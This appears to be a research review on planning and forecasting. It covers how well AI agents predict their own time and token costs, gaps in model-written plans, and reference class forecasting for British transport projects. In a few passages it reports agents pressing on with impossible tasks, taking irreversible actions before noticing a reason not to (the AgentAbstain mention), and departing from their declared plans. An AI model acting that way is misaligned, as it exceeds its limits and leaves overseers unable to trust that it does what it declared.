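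Human judgments of difficulty would not have predicted cost much better. Experts had sorted the 500 tasks by how long they thought a professional developer would need. On about 7% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes, agents used more tokens than they did on the average task rated at over an hour.

A single number also doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) had agents built on models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 predict a range for their total token use before starting. The total was supposed to have a 5% chance of falling below the range and a 5% chance of falling above it, so the range should contain the total 90% of the time. On 48 tasks that agents ran repeatedly, the agents' ranges contained the total 53% of the time. Ranges that a program learned from past runs contained it 82% of the time, but they were about twice as wide.

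### New forecasts at every turn

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can revise a budget as the work goes on, as a project manager normally would. GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B each ran in four environments: the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, questions that require a search engine, software repairs from SWE-bench, and a simulated business that orders and stores goods. The budget was in tokens for the first three, while the simulated business had separate limits on money, storage space and number of weeks.

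Lin and colleagues recorded a complete run, then replayed it to the same model one turn at a time. At each turn, they gave the model a summary of what it had used so far and asked how much more it would need to finish. Each answer was either a range or a judgment that the task could not be finished within the budget. Because they asked only after the run, the tokens spent on forecasting did not count toward its total.

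For successful runs, a range scored zero if it did not contain the actual remaining use. Otherwise it scored 1 minus the range's width divided by the actual figure. If the agent went on to use 1,000 more tokens, a range of 800 to 1,100 scored 1 − 300/1,000 = 0.7, while a range of 500 to 900 scored zero.

In all 20 pairs of model and environment, the ranges that missed were more often too low than too high. This was true throughout the runs, although misses on the high side became more common later. Qwen and Gemini were the most optimistic, and the Claude models came closest to an even balance. On software repairs, the share of ranges that contained the actual figure varied from 6.5% for Qwen to 44% for GPT-5.2. The instructions asked for ranges as narrow as possible but didn't specify a confidence level, so there is no target to compare these shares with.

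Models that completed more tasks were only slightly better at forecasting (a correlation of about 0.35), and seeing more of the run did not reliably help. Lin and colleagues scored how well each model judged whether a run could still succeed, giving equal weight to runs that succeeded and runs that failed. Gemini's score on Sokoban rose from 40% on the first turn alone to 62% across all turns, while Qwen's score on software repairs fell from 48% to 35%.

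The models were also slow to recognize failure. When a failing run had used 60% of its budget, they still judged that it could succeed in more than 70% of cases, and this share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Gemini was an exception on Sokoban, where it was good at identifying failing runs. Three of the five models never correctly flagged a failing search run, but those runs lasted only two to four turns on average, which gave the models little to judge from.

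Comparing the agents' forecasts with a simple calculation gives some idea of what their judgment added. For the simulated business, Lin and colleagues calculated what the remaining turns would use if each used the average amount per turn so far. The agents usually forecast storage space more accurately than this calculation, especially early in the run. For money, the calculation was often about as good.

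### Why time and tokens go in opposite directions

The most obvious explanation for the clock-time errors is that models learned about durations from human text, which contains much more about how long programming takes a person than about how long it takes a model. To test how much the forecasts depend on who does the task, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko changed one phrase in the request over 4,100 sessions, asking how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". Claude Fable 5 forecast about four times as long for the professional as for itself, and Sol about three times. Replacing "complete" with "finish" changed the forecasts by only about 10%.

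So the agents allowed for being faster than people, but apparently not by enough. Three agents with different speeds all gave a median estimate of 15 minutes, which also suggests that they relied on a general idea of how long such tasks take and adjusted little for their own speed. Human durations can't explain the agents' token estimates, because people don't measure their work in tokens and so left no figures to copy.

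Garikaparthi stresses that a model has no access to its own speed. The same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-center chip and 20 on a consumer one, and the model can't tell from the prompt which is in use. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that agents also depend on outside evidence to judge how much time has already passed. They asked agents how long 23 finished runs had taken. Sol's answers were typically off by a factor of 1.07 when the record of the run was intact, and by a factor of 5.4 after the researchers removed timestamps and other clues about time. Without those clues, Astra and Fable 5.1 were typically off by a factor of about 2.6.

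But a clock only measures time that has already passed. Astra could check the time, and when users asked it to work for a set period, it was typically off by a factor of only 1.18, but its forecasts of how long a task would take were off by a factor of 2.9. In Lin's experiment, the models received a running total of their use at every turn and still guessed too low. Not having a clock makes forecasts less accurate, but it doesn't explain why they err in a particular direction.

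Telling a model about an earlier mistake seems to improve its later forecasts somewhat. Garikaparthi had GPT-5 forecast and complete five tasks, told it how far off it had been on one of them, and then gave it five more. Its average overestimate fell from a factor of 13.2 to 2.3. However, the new tasks may have been easier to forecast, and some forecasts were still wrong by a factor of two to four.

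For tokens, a likely cause is that every time an agent calls the model, it resends the conversation so far, including the files it has opened and the results of its commands. According to Ouyang and colleagues, if one stretch of work adds *g* tokens to the conversation and the next stretch makes *n* calls, the total rises by *n* × *g*.

Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens, each call adds 2,000 more, and the model rereads all the earlier text on every call. Over *K* calls, the model reads 10,000*K* + 2,000 × *K*(*K* − 1)/2 tokens. That is 580,000 tokens for 20 calls and 1,960,000 for 40, so doubling the number of calls more than triples the input. If the task took 40 calls, a forecast based on 20 would be about 70% too low. A forecast that assumed 40 calls but counted each piece of text only once would be 88,000 tokens, too low by a factor of about 22.

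This fits Bai and colleagues' finding that agents underestimated input tokens the most. In their detailed study of Sonnet 4.5, reread text was the largest part of the bill at every stage, even though providers charge much less for it than for new text.

However, rereading can't be the whole explanation, because Lin and colleagues counted only new tokens at each turn and their agents still guessed too low. The ranges were also mostly too low in the simulated business, where the budget had nothing to do with tokens. In these cases, as in Bai's, an agent may expect too little work, leaving out wrong turns, repeated attempts and checks.

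An agent can underestimate the number of steps in a task and still overestimate how long the task will take, because its time forecast also depends on how long it expects each step to take. If an agent expects 20 steps of one minute each, it will forecast 20 minutes. If the task actually takes 40 steps of ten seconds each, the agent will finish in under 7 minutes, a third of the forecast.

This remains a conjecture because none of these studies collected time and token forecasts for the same runs. The contrast between time and tokens could also come partly from differences in models, tasks and instructions. GPT-5 is the closest comparison. It overestimated its time in Garikaparthi's tests and underestimated its tokens in Bai's, but the tasks were very different.

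### Is this the planning fallacy?

The token results look most like human planning. The forecasts were too low and usually stayed too low as the work went on, and the agents were slow to accept that a run was failing. The repeated edits in expensive runs resemble the delays people leave out when they imagine a project going as planned.

Most of the agents' forecasts of clock time were too long, including those of Astra and Fable 5.1, which contradicts any simple claim that agents share the human tendency to underestimate. These overestimates aren't evidence of caution, because an agent can allow too much time without having considered what might go wrong. Forecasts made that way can also be too short, as most of GPT-4o's were for its ten-minute runs.

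Forecasting less time for itself than for a human professional is not a sign of favoritism, since an agent usually is faster.

Even the token results don't show that agents ignore a known record of similar tasks. Bai's agents had no record of how many tokens similar repairs had used. Lin's agents did know how many tokens their run had used so far, which makes their optimism harder to excuse. But a run's early turns may be a poor guide to how it will end, and nobody showed those agents how many more tokens similar runs had needed from the same point, which is the kind of information Kahneman asked Fox for when they were working on the textbook.

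## Do plans written by models leave out steps and risks?

Plans written by models often leave out necessary steps and precautions. In a simulated kitchen, 29% to 56% of the plans written by six models contained a mistake that let the cooking continue but spoiled the dish or left a hazard. The stronger models avoided many of these mistakes when a prompt told them what to check, so they had probably left out things they already knew.

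### Mistakes that surface later

*SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) asked models to turn 100 recipes into lists of actions for a household robot, such as grabbing an egg or switching on the stove. The recipes averaged about 27 actions. A program carried out each plan in a simulated kitchen with 77 kinds of action and 262 objects, tracking what the robot was holding, which containers were open and what the raw meat had touched.

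An immediate failure breaks a rule for the current action, as when the robot tries to pick up a loaf while already holding a bowl. Slicing raw chicken and then cutting salad vegetables on the same unwashed board is a latent failure, because no action breaks such a rule but the salad is unsafe to eat. The program finds latent failures by inspecting the food and appliances after the last step. The robot can still fix some of them, such as by turning off a forgotten oven, but others are irreversible, such as the contaminated salad.

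Only 17 out of 100 plans by the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, were free of both kinds of failure. Depending on the model, between 20% and 45% of plans contained an irreversible failure. The most common latent failure was not tracking how contamination spreads between objects. Models also left out precautions that recipes don't spell out, such as washing dirty eggs, and didn't include turning appliances off once the dish was ready.

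Lu and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, the model reviewed its draft against a checklist that covered food safety, appliances and missing steps. In the second, called counterfactual foresight, it had to predict each action's effects before adding it to the plan, check for hazards, and revise the action if necessary. The table gives the percentage of plans with at least one failure of each kind.

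| Model | Immediate: no remedy | Immediate: review | Immediate: foresight | Latent: no remedy | Latent: review | Latent: foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74 | 63 | 38 | 56 | 14 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85 | 47 | 35 | 29 | 16 | 20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66 | 68 | 75 | 32 | 29 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96 | 97 | 62 | 48 | 42 | 35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99 | 98 | 99 | 52 | 46 | 43 |
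| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99 | 99 | 99 | 46 | 39 | 37 |

For GPT-5.4 and Claude, both remedies greatly reduced latent failures, and foresight was clearly better at preventing immediate ones. With foresight, about half of the two models' plans had no failures. However, the foresight runs also used a higher reasoning setting for GPT-5.4 and extended thinking for Claude, which could explain part of the improvement.

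A further test on GPT-5.4 suggests that the instructions mattered too. Telling the model only to track the kitchen's state cut immediate failures from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan but left latent failures unchanged at about 1.1. Telling it only to check for hazards halved the latent failures and barely affected the immediate ones. If more thinking were the whole explanation, we would expect each instruction to reduce both kinds of failure.

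Feedback during the work did not prevent latent failures. When GPT-5.4 could see the state of the kitchen after every action, immediate failures fell to 0.06 per plan, but latent failures rose to 1.98. Lu and colleagues attribute the rise to the extra actions the model took while recovering from errors, because each extra action could contaminate something.

### Broken rules and impossible tasks

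Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, checked plans for 50 tasks described in ordinary English, such as delivering packages by truck and plane or moving hospital patients between beds. A hidden formal model of each task specified which actions were possible in each state. A plan was valid if every action was possible in the state left by the previous ones and the final state met the goal. Ten tasks had no valid plan, for example because the destination city had no truck. For the other 40, the shortest valid plan took between 2 and 63 actions, and all but five of these tasks needed fewer than 30.

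The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Across six ways of prompting them, 46% to 64% of the plans for solvable tasks included an impossible action, and these plans made up 89% of the failures. The best combination of model and prompt solved 31 of the 40 tasks. When the models acted one step at a time and a single impossible action ended the run, none solved more than 16. They could have checked the current state before acting, but did so only 7% of the time.

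The models identified impossible tasks as impossible in only 32 of 360 attempts. They wrongly declared a solvable task impossible just once in 1,440 attempts.

These old models don't reason at length before answering, and newer ones are much better at following explicit rules. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested several generations of models on 360 formally specified planning tasks, some of which required hundreds of actions. GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best conventional planning program solved 234. But these tasks spelled out every rule that mattered, whereas many of the latent failures in the kitchen came from breaking hygiene rules that weren't in the recipe.

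Newer models still attempt impossible tasks. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) took tasks that agents could complete and removed the tools that every successful run had used. They told the models to stop if the necessary tools were missing. Averaged over four sets of tasks, GPT-5.5 carried on 23.5% of the time and Qwen3.5-9B 73.9%. A model that refused every task would score perfectly on this measure, so the scores don't show how well the models distinguish possible from impossible tasks. GPT-5.5 completed 51% of the original tasks, compared with 56% to 60% for the DeepSeek and Qwen models, so it may have been more likely to stop whether or not a task was possible.

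Recognizing the problem eventually may not be enough. Some agents in *AgentAbstain* (2026) took irreversible actions before they noticed the reason not to act.

### Research ideas before and after the experiments

A research proposal is a longer and looser plan, and its weaknesses may emerge only when someone tries it. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas about how to prompt language models. Each researcher got one idea at random, without knowing whether a human expert or an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written it. They spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Expert reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, then scored the 43 papers from 1 to 10. Other experts had already scored the same ideas as written proposals in an earlier study.

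| | Human ideas: before | Human ideas: after | AI ideas: before | AI ideas: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas started with higher scores than the human ideas, but their scores fell significantly more on all four measures. They ended up below the human ideas, though with only 19 human and 24 AI projects, that final difference could be due to chance. Human experts gave all the ratings, so the study shows that readers were too optimistic about the model's ideas, but it didn't measure what the model itself expected.

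The human ideas are an example of calibration without discrimination. Reviewers' average rating for effectiveness was almost exactly right, but the ratings before and after execution had a correlation of only 0.02, so the early ratings didn't help in choosing which idea to pursue. For the AI ideas, the correlation was 0.17 for effectiveness and −0.32 for excitement. With 24 ideas, even a correlation of −0.32 could easily be due to chance.

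Some AI ideas were impossible to carry out as written. One relied on a dataset that didn't exist, and another on datasets that lacked the speaker information the experiment needed. Six included evaluations by human raters, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. They made no such change to the human ideas. Excluding these six ideas did not alter the main result, though, and the human ideas also had gaps. Researchers filled in or changed prompt details 13 times for the 19 human ideas and 7 times for the 24 AI ideas. Si and colleagues think the larger reason for the drop is that experiments exposed weaknesses reviewers had overlooked on paper, such as missing comparisons, high computing costs and methods that didn't work.

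Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaAMBIG*, checked the original text of the 24 AI ideas and confirmed that seven left open a decision that would materially change the method. For example, one idea relied on an "Empathy Quotient" without explaining how to compute it. More than seven ideas probably had such gaps, because the researchers used a model to look for at most one gap in each proposal, and models are poor at finding them.

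In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), newer models both wrote research ideas and implemented them. GPT-5 wrote code that ran for between 42% and 78% of other models' ideas. On one reinforcement-learning task, 84% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas led to code that ran when Claude implemented them, compared with 42% of the same ideas when GPT-5 implemented them. Claude may have been better at filling the gaps in its own ideas, or just better at programming this task.

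### How closely agents follow their plans

A complete plan can also fail because the agent doesn't follow it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.6, DeepSeek-V4 and Gemma 4 each write plans and pass them to a general-purpose agent built on the same model. They counted a plan as followed if the agent carried out every checkable step in the planned order, even if it took other actions in between. Agents followed their plans in 12% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. On one set of web tasks, DeepSeek-V4 followed 39% of plans with four or five steps but only 10% of plans with eight to ten.

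Software that forced the agent to follow the plan's structure raised success from 48% to 92% on simulated household tasks and from 36% to 44% on software repairs. On the household tasks, the version that worked best tried several plans and kept the most promising run, so some of the gain probably came from the extra attempts.

In ordinary use, departing from a plan may do no harm. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared plans with action logs in 2,646 real coding sessions, most of them with Claude Code. The median session had 6 planned steps and 59 actions, although one step, such as fixing a bug, can take many actions. Agents abandoned 28% of their planned steps on average. Yet developers were no more likely to correct the code later when an agent had strayed further from its plan (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.74 to 1.35). The study matched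 plans to actions only by broad type, such as reading or writing, so an agent that planned to edit one file and edited another would count as having followed its plan.

### The arithmetic of missing steps

A few missing steps can make a forecast much too high. Suppose a plan lists ten steps, each with a 95% chance of success. If the steps are independent and any failure ruins the plan, the plan has a 60% chance of success. If the work also needs four unlisted steps that are equally reliable, the chance is 0.95¹⁴, or 49%. A forecast based only on the listed steps would be 11 percentage points too high, even if the estimate for each of those steps were right.

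This assumes the agent discovers and attempts the four extra steps as it works. If it never takes a necessary step, such as adding baking powder to a cake, the plan fails no matter how reliable the other steps are.

An agent that can notice and repair its errors is less affected by missing steps. If it repairs half of those errors, each step effectively succeeds 97.5% of the time.

| Share of errors repaired | Forecast from 10 listed steps | Actual chance with 14 steps |
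|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 49% |
| Half | 78% | 70% |
| Four in five | 90% | 87% |

Latent failures limit how much repair can help. About two in five of GPT-5.4's failures in the kitchen were latent. If an agent repaired every error except the latent ones, each step would succeed 98% of the time and the whole 14-step plan would succeed 75% of the time.

The independence assumption may also be too pessimistic. Without either remedy, GPT-5.4 made 2.86 mistakes per plan. If those mistakes had been spread at random over plans of about 27 actions, about 5% of the plans would have had no mistakes, but 13% had none. The mistakes were concentrated in some plans, partly because some recipes are longer and harder than others. When failures cluster like this, multiplying the average success rates of the steps underestimates the chance that the whole plan will succeed.

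Adding four steps to every plan before forecasting might correct the forecasts on average, but like a single base rate, it would not help rank the plans. Ranking them would require some idea of which plans had gaps.

### Omission without optimism

A planner can leave out steps even if it isn't biased toward good news. It may lack the information that a step is necessary, or have that information but fail to use it. The forecast will still usually be too optimistic, because a missing step makes the work look easier than it is.

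The kitchen results suggest that GPT-5.4 and Claude often had the knowledge they needed but didn't apply it. Seymour Fox similarly knew the record of other textbook teams but didn't use it in his forecast. A general reminder about food safety prevented many of the two models' latent failures, although it didn't specify where in the recipe they would occur. The same reminders hardly helped Llama 3.3 or Qwen 3.5, which may have lacked the knowledge or been unable to apply it.

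One sign of optimism is that a model's mistakes mostly go in one direction. Ma and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol whether descriptions of research methods were complete enough to implement. It accepted 31% of the incomplete descriptions and rejected 34% of the complete ones, so it was bad at telling them apart but showed no tendency to assume that descriptions were complete.

The model's main difficulty was finding what was missing. It identified the important gap in 40.5% of 163 incomplete descriptions, and in only 16% when it also had to classify the gap. When the researchers told it what the gap was, about 80% of its questions or requests for evidence would have resolved the gap. Most of these gaps came from published papers and their code, so human researchers had left them there.

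Errors in judging whether a task was possible were much more one-sided. The four older models failed to identify 91% of the impossible tasks and almost never rejected a possible one. This looks like optimism, but the models may also simply produce a plan whenever someone asks for one. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues did not ask the models how likely their plans were to work, so a model might have submitted a plan that it would have rated unlikely to succeed.

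## How accurate is reference class forecasting on human projects?

Reference class forecasting can bring the average budget close to the average cost, but planners can't use it to identify which of several similar projects will overrun the most. Plans for roads and railways leave things out, as the models' kitchen plans did, and the method adds money for these omissions without identifying them. Several governments now use it. The best evidence that it works comes from 39 British transport projects, and much of the rest comes from smaller studies or from forecasts that researchers reconstructed after the projects had finished.

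### Turning past overruns into an uplift

In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006), the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg turned Kahneman and Tversky's idea into a budgeting procedure. Planners choose a reference class of finished projects, large enough for statistics but narrow enough that its members resemble the new project. For each past project, they calculate the overrun by dividing the actual cost by the estimated cost, after removing inflation, and subtracting one. They then decide what chance of exceeding the budget they will accept, and look up the uplift that would have kept enough of the past projects within budget.

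Let *F*(*x*) be the share of past projects that overran by no more than *x*, and let *r* be the acceptable chance of overrun. The uplift *u* is the value for which *F*(*u*) = 1 − *r*, and the budget is the original estimate times (1 + *u*).

Suppose ten finished roads overran by −5%, 0%, 3%, 10%, 12%, 18%, 24%, 32%, 45% and 65%. An uplift of 32% would have covered eight of the ten, so planners who accept a 20% chance of overrun add 32%. Those who accept only a 10% chance add 45%, and those who accept an even chance can add any figure between 12% and 18%, such as the midpoint of 15%.

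I chose these numbers to match the real uplifts for roads, which Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi derived for the UK Department for Transport in 2004 from 172 projects.

With those uplifts, a road estimated at £100 million gets a budget of £115 million, £132 million or £145 million, depending on the risk the planners accept. From August 2004, local authorities seeking government money for transport projects had to add such uplifts.

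The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) explains that planners can then adjust the uplift if the new project is more or less risky than the class. This could reintroduce the original optimism, since most planners can find a reason to think their project is safer than others. Flyvbjerg therefore allows a lower uplift only when managers have evidence that they estimate costs significantly better than their colleagues did.

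An uplift multiplies every estimate in a class by the same factor, regardless of the forecaster's skill at telling good projects from bad ones. Roads estimated at £100 million and £200 million become £132 million and £264 million. The 1979 formula for book sales instead pulled each estimate toward the class average by an amount that depended on that skill.

### The British guidance, then and now

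The Department for Transport's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) rebuilt the reference classes with far more projects. The table shows the uplifts at final approval.

| Class | Projects, 2004 | Even chance of overrun, 2004 | 20% chance, 2004 | Projects, 2020 | Even chance, 2020 | 20% chance, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 172 | 15% | 32% | 977 | 16% | 47% |
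| Rail | 46 | 40% | 57% | 355 | 19% | 60% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 23% | 55% | 117 | 20% | 62% |

Between the 2004 and 2020 classes, the rail uplift for an even chance of overrun fell by more than half, while the uplift for a 20% chance hardly changed. Only 3 of the 46 rail projects in the 2004 class were British, and only 18 of the 355 in the 2020 class. A rail uplift can change a great deal depending on which projects are in the sample.

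The Department for Transport revised its guidance in July 2021 to reflect the new research. Planners used to add the uplift to the average cost from a risk assessment, in which they list possible problems and estimate the chance and cost of each. The department now tells them to add it to the base cost, before any allowance for risk. *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (2024), since replaced by a newer edition, treats the risk assessment and the uplift as alternative ways of reporting a project's cost, but recommends both for managing it. As a project advances and its risks become clearer, planners can give the risk assessment more weight.

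### The Edinburgh tram

Planners first used the 2004 uplifts on Edinburgh's proposed tram Line 2. Its promoter, a company owned by the city council, estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingency and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. In October 2004 the engineering consultancy Ove Arup reviewed the figures for a committee of the Scottish Parliament. Using the rail uplifts, it calculated that a budget of £357 million would have an even chance of being enough, and £400 million an 80% chance. According to Flyvbjerg, Arup warned that even these figures were probably low, because the uplifts were meant for projects at final approval and Line 2 was at a much earlier stage.

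The city's tram line opened in 2014 at a cost of about £776 million. That figure is only roughly comparable with the 2004 forecast, which excluded inflation and covered Line 2 before planners merged it with part of another line and then shortened the route. But even if prices had risen by 30%, removing that inflation would leave a final cost of about £600 million, about 50% more than the higher of Arup's two figures.

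The outside view was therefore closer than the promoter's estimate, but still far too low. One project can't show that the uplifts were wrong, since a fifth of projects should exceed a budget set at the 80% level. The forecast also depended heavily on which projects were in the class. With the 2020 uplifts, a budget with an even chance of being enough would have been £303 million, so the promoter's £320 million would have looked adequate.

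### British budgets since 2003

Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, examined 39 large British transport projects that received government approval after 2003 and were complete before 2019. Their budgets included uplifts meant to give each project an even chance of staying within budget. Costs exceeded budgets by 5% on average, compared with 38% in a Treasury study of 50 earlier public projects. Of the 39 projects, 62% stayed within budget.

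The forecasts were well calibrated or slightly cautious. If each project had a 50% chance of staying within budget, 24 or more of the 39 would do so about one time in ten, so the extra 12 percentage points could be luck.

The fall from 38% to 5% overstates the method's effect. Adding 15% to every estimate would reduce an average overrun of 38% to 20% (1.38 ÷ 1.15 = 1.20), so something else must explain the rest. The mix of projects is a likely reason, because 35 of Park's 39 were roads, while the Treasury had studied a broader range of public projects. Roads in Flyvbjerg's data overran by 20.4% on average. A 15% uplift would reduce that to 4.7%, and the roads in Park's sample overran by 4.66%. The close match is partly luck, but it suggests that estimates before the uplift were still about as optimistic as they had been, and that the uplift only lowered the average overrun.

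The forecasts for individual projects remained poor. Overruns among the 39 projects ranged from −58% to 176%, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. Park also examined 68 American projects whose planners had used simulations to set budgets with a 70% chance of being enough. Only 53% stayed within budget, so the American budgets were worse calibrated. Their overruns varied less, however, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points.

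Park's sample leaves out canceled and unfinished projects, which probably include some of the worst. It also covers only cost increases after the design was complete, although much of a project's cost increase happens earlier.

### Comparisons with other methods

*Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) compared the method with two common alternatives, Monte Carlo simulation and earned value management. Monte Carlo simulation plays a project out many times with randomly varied costs and durations. Earned value management projects the final cost and date from the work done and money spent so far. Reference class forecasting was the most accurate of the three for both cost and time.

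However, the comparison used a single construction project, according to *Reference class forecasting*, a review of 61 articles on the method by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025). Batselier and Vanhoucke tried four reference classes, from construction projects in general to office finishing work, and reference class forecasting did best only when the class was similar enough to the project. They reported the same ranking of methods in a 2017 study of 23 projects. They also credited reference class forecasting with greater stability, but a forecast that nobody updates will be stable whether or not it is right.

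Themsen (2019), in *The Processes of Public Megaproject Cost Estimation*, followed a Danish public project worth billions of kroner and found, by contrast, that the method did not make its cost estimates more accurate. Themsen argues that a network of people and tools, each with biases, produces an estimate, so a statistical correction is itself part of the process it is meant to correct. Like the 2016 comparison, this study covers only one project, so it can't show how often the method fails. It does give a reason to doubt that the outside view bypasses human judgment, since people still choose the class, the starting estimate and the acceptable risk.

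Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam ran a broader test in *Reference Class Forecasting to improve time and cost forecasts*. They interviewed 76 project managers about which properties make projects similar, then used the six best to group 52 real projects into classes. In preliminary results, the method improved forecasts by an average of 4.3 percentage points for time and 2.6 for cost. Matching on one property improved time forecasts by 2.2 points, and matching on five improved them by 6.9. A version that also allowed for the variance within each class made forecasts worse, probably by overcorrecting them.

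Matching projects more closely soon leaves too few in each class. Five properties with two values each would divide 52 projects among 32 possible classes, an average of fewer than two projects per class. *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations* (2021), by the same researchers, describes this tradeoff between similarity and reliability.

The best method may also depend on the stage of planning. Cantarelli and colleagues review studies of 420 Turkish public buildings in which reference class forecasting was the most accurate method before the design stage, but regression and a related technique were more accurate once detailed estimates were available. Icelandic road planners had little to gain from reference class forecasting at any stage, because their forecasts were already fairly accurate.

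### Optimism, deception or ordinary error?

Flyvbjerg argues that overruns come from bias rather than poor data. Rail projects overran by 45% on average, and cost forecasts for transport projects had not improved in 70 years. If poor data were the cause, estimates would be too high about as often as too low, and they would improve as the data did. Some of the bias is honest optimism. The rest is what Flyvbjerg calls strategic misrepresentation, in which promoters deliberately understate costs to win funding over competing projects.

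A positive average overrun is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because costs can rise much further than they can fall. The IT projects in the Department for Transport's 2020 data had a median overrun of 0% but an average of 42%, so the average can be high even when half the estimates are sufficient. The evidence of bias is stronger for roads and rail, where about eight in ten road projects and seven in ten rail projects overran.

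Peter Love, Lavagnon Ika and others put more weight on complexity, uncertainty and the limits of forecasting. In Cantarelli and colleagues' summary, this group argues that estimators are sometimes too pessimistic, and that large projects have teams of estimators who may correct one another, unlike the individuals in the original psychology experiments. Ika, Love and Jeffrey Pinto have since argued that bias and error both contribute.

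An uplift can work whichever side of this dispute is right, as long as new projects overrun about as much as old ones did. That may not hold if promoters deliberately lower their estimates to offset the uplift. A promoter who wants a road to appear to cost £100 million, and knows that officials will add 32%, can submit an estimate of £76 million. Flyvbjerg expects little from the method where promoters have strong incentives to understate costs, unless independent reviewers check the forecasts and promoters are penalized for misleading ones. Kahneman was more hopeful. He told Park in 2015 that the method should also reduce deliberate bias if independent agencies did the checking. The low average overrun in Park's sample suggests that British promoters did not cut their estimates by enough to cancel the uplift.

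### Where to start measuring

The size of an overrun depends on which estimate counts as the original. Suppose planners first price a road at £100 million, approve it at £130 million after adding two junctions, and finish it for £140 million. The overrun is 40% measured against the first estimate and about 8% against the approved one. Critics such as Love object to treating the cost of later scope changes as a forecasting error. Flyvbjerg's side replies that bias is still the root cause, since planners who have seen earlier projects grow should expect theirs to grow too.

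When budgeting, planners can use either starting point, as long as they use the same one for the reference class and the new project. Arup broke this rule in its Edinburgh forecast by applying uplifts meant for approved projects to an early estimate. The Department for Transport has since built separate distributions for earlier stages of planning, when the risks are larger.

Love and colleagues call reference class forecasting a "contingency on a contingency", because planners may add an uplift to an estimate that already includes money for risk. The department removed contingencies from the estimates in its 2020 data, and its rule of adding uplifts to the base cost avoids counting the same risk twice.

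### Extreme overruns and loose budgets

A few very large overruns can raise the average cost well above the typical cost. If the worst of the ten invented roads had overrun by 650% instead of 65%, the average overrun would have risen from 20% to 79%, but the uplifts for a 50%, 20% or 10% chance of overrun would not have changed.

This matters most to a government that pays for many projects. Flyvbjerg recommends that such investors add the even-chance uplift, which is the median overrun, reasoning that savings on some projects will offset overruns on others. But savings are usually smaller than overruns, so the investor would need to add the average overrun instead. For roads, the 2004 figures put that at about 20% instead of 15%. For the IT projects in the 2020 data, the even-chance uplift is zero, but the average overrun is 42%, even after excluding the most extreme 5% of projects at each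 end.

Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner accept that nobody can afford to budget for the worst cases, and recommend finding the most likely causes of extreme overruns and preventing them. Pinto objects that planners cannot calculate how much a given precaution should lower the uplift. Following the advice also returns planners to the inside view.

A generous budget may itself cause overspending. Flyvbjerg acknowledges the construction industry saying that reserves get spent because they are there, and recommends tight contracts and incentives to control costs. In Park's sample the median project cost 5% less than its budget, so many managers did not spend everything they had, though they may still have spent more than they would have with a smaller budget. Cantarelli and colleagues call for research that tracks what happens to the extra money after the uplift.

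### Ranking projects

A fair test of the method needs projects that did not help to set the uplift. Park's 39 projects qualify because the 2004 classes consisted of projects that were already complete. Servranckx and colleagues used cross-validation on their 52 projects, repeatedly holding some back and forecasting them from the rest. The thousands of projects in the 2020 classes don't provide a fair test, because they were used to set the uplifts.

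Neither test measured how well the forecasts ranked projects by their overruns. Like a single base rate, an uplift can't rank the projects within its class, so the method can only rank one class above another. In Flyvbjerg's data, rail projects overran by 45% on average with a standard deviation of 38 points, and roads by 20% with a standard deviation of 30. If both followed bell curves, which is only roughly true, a random rail project would have a larger overrun than a random road project about 69% of the time. That helps a government choose between a railway and a road, but not between two roads. The comparison between classes may also be less informative now, since the median overruns in the 2020 data are 19% for rail and 16% for roads.

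Cantarelli and colleagues report that Jenkins, Olasehinde-Williams and Baurzhan (2022) studied 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank and found that budgeting with reference classes would have stopped some dams that lost money. It would also have stopped dams whose benefits exceeded their costs, and overall the dams would have been no better an investment.

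## Which past cases should an agent's plan be compared with?

The best past cases to compare with a plan are recent runs by the same model, on tasks of the same kind and length, graded by the same standard. Few such runs usually exist, so a forecaster usually has to add less similar cases or do a trial run.

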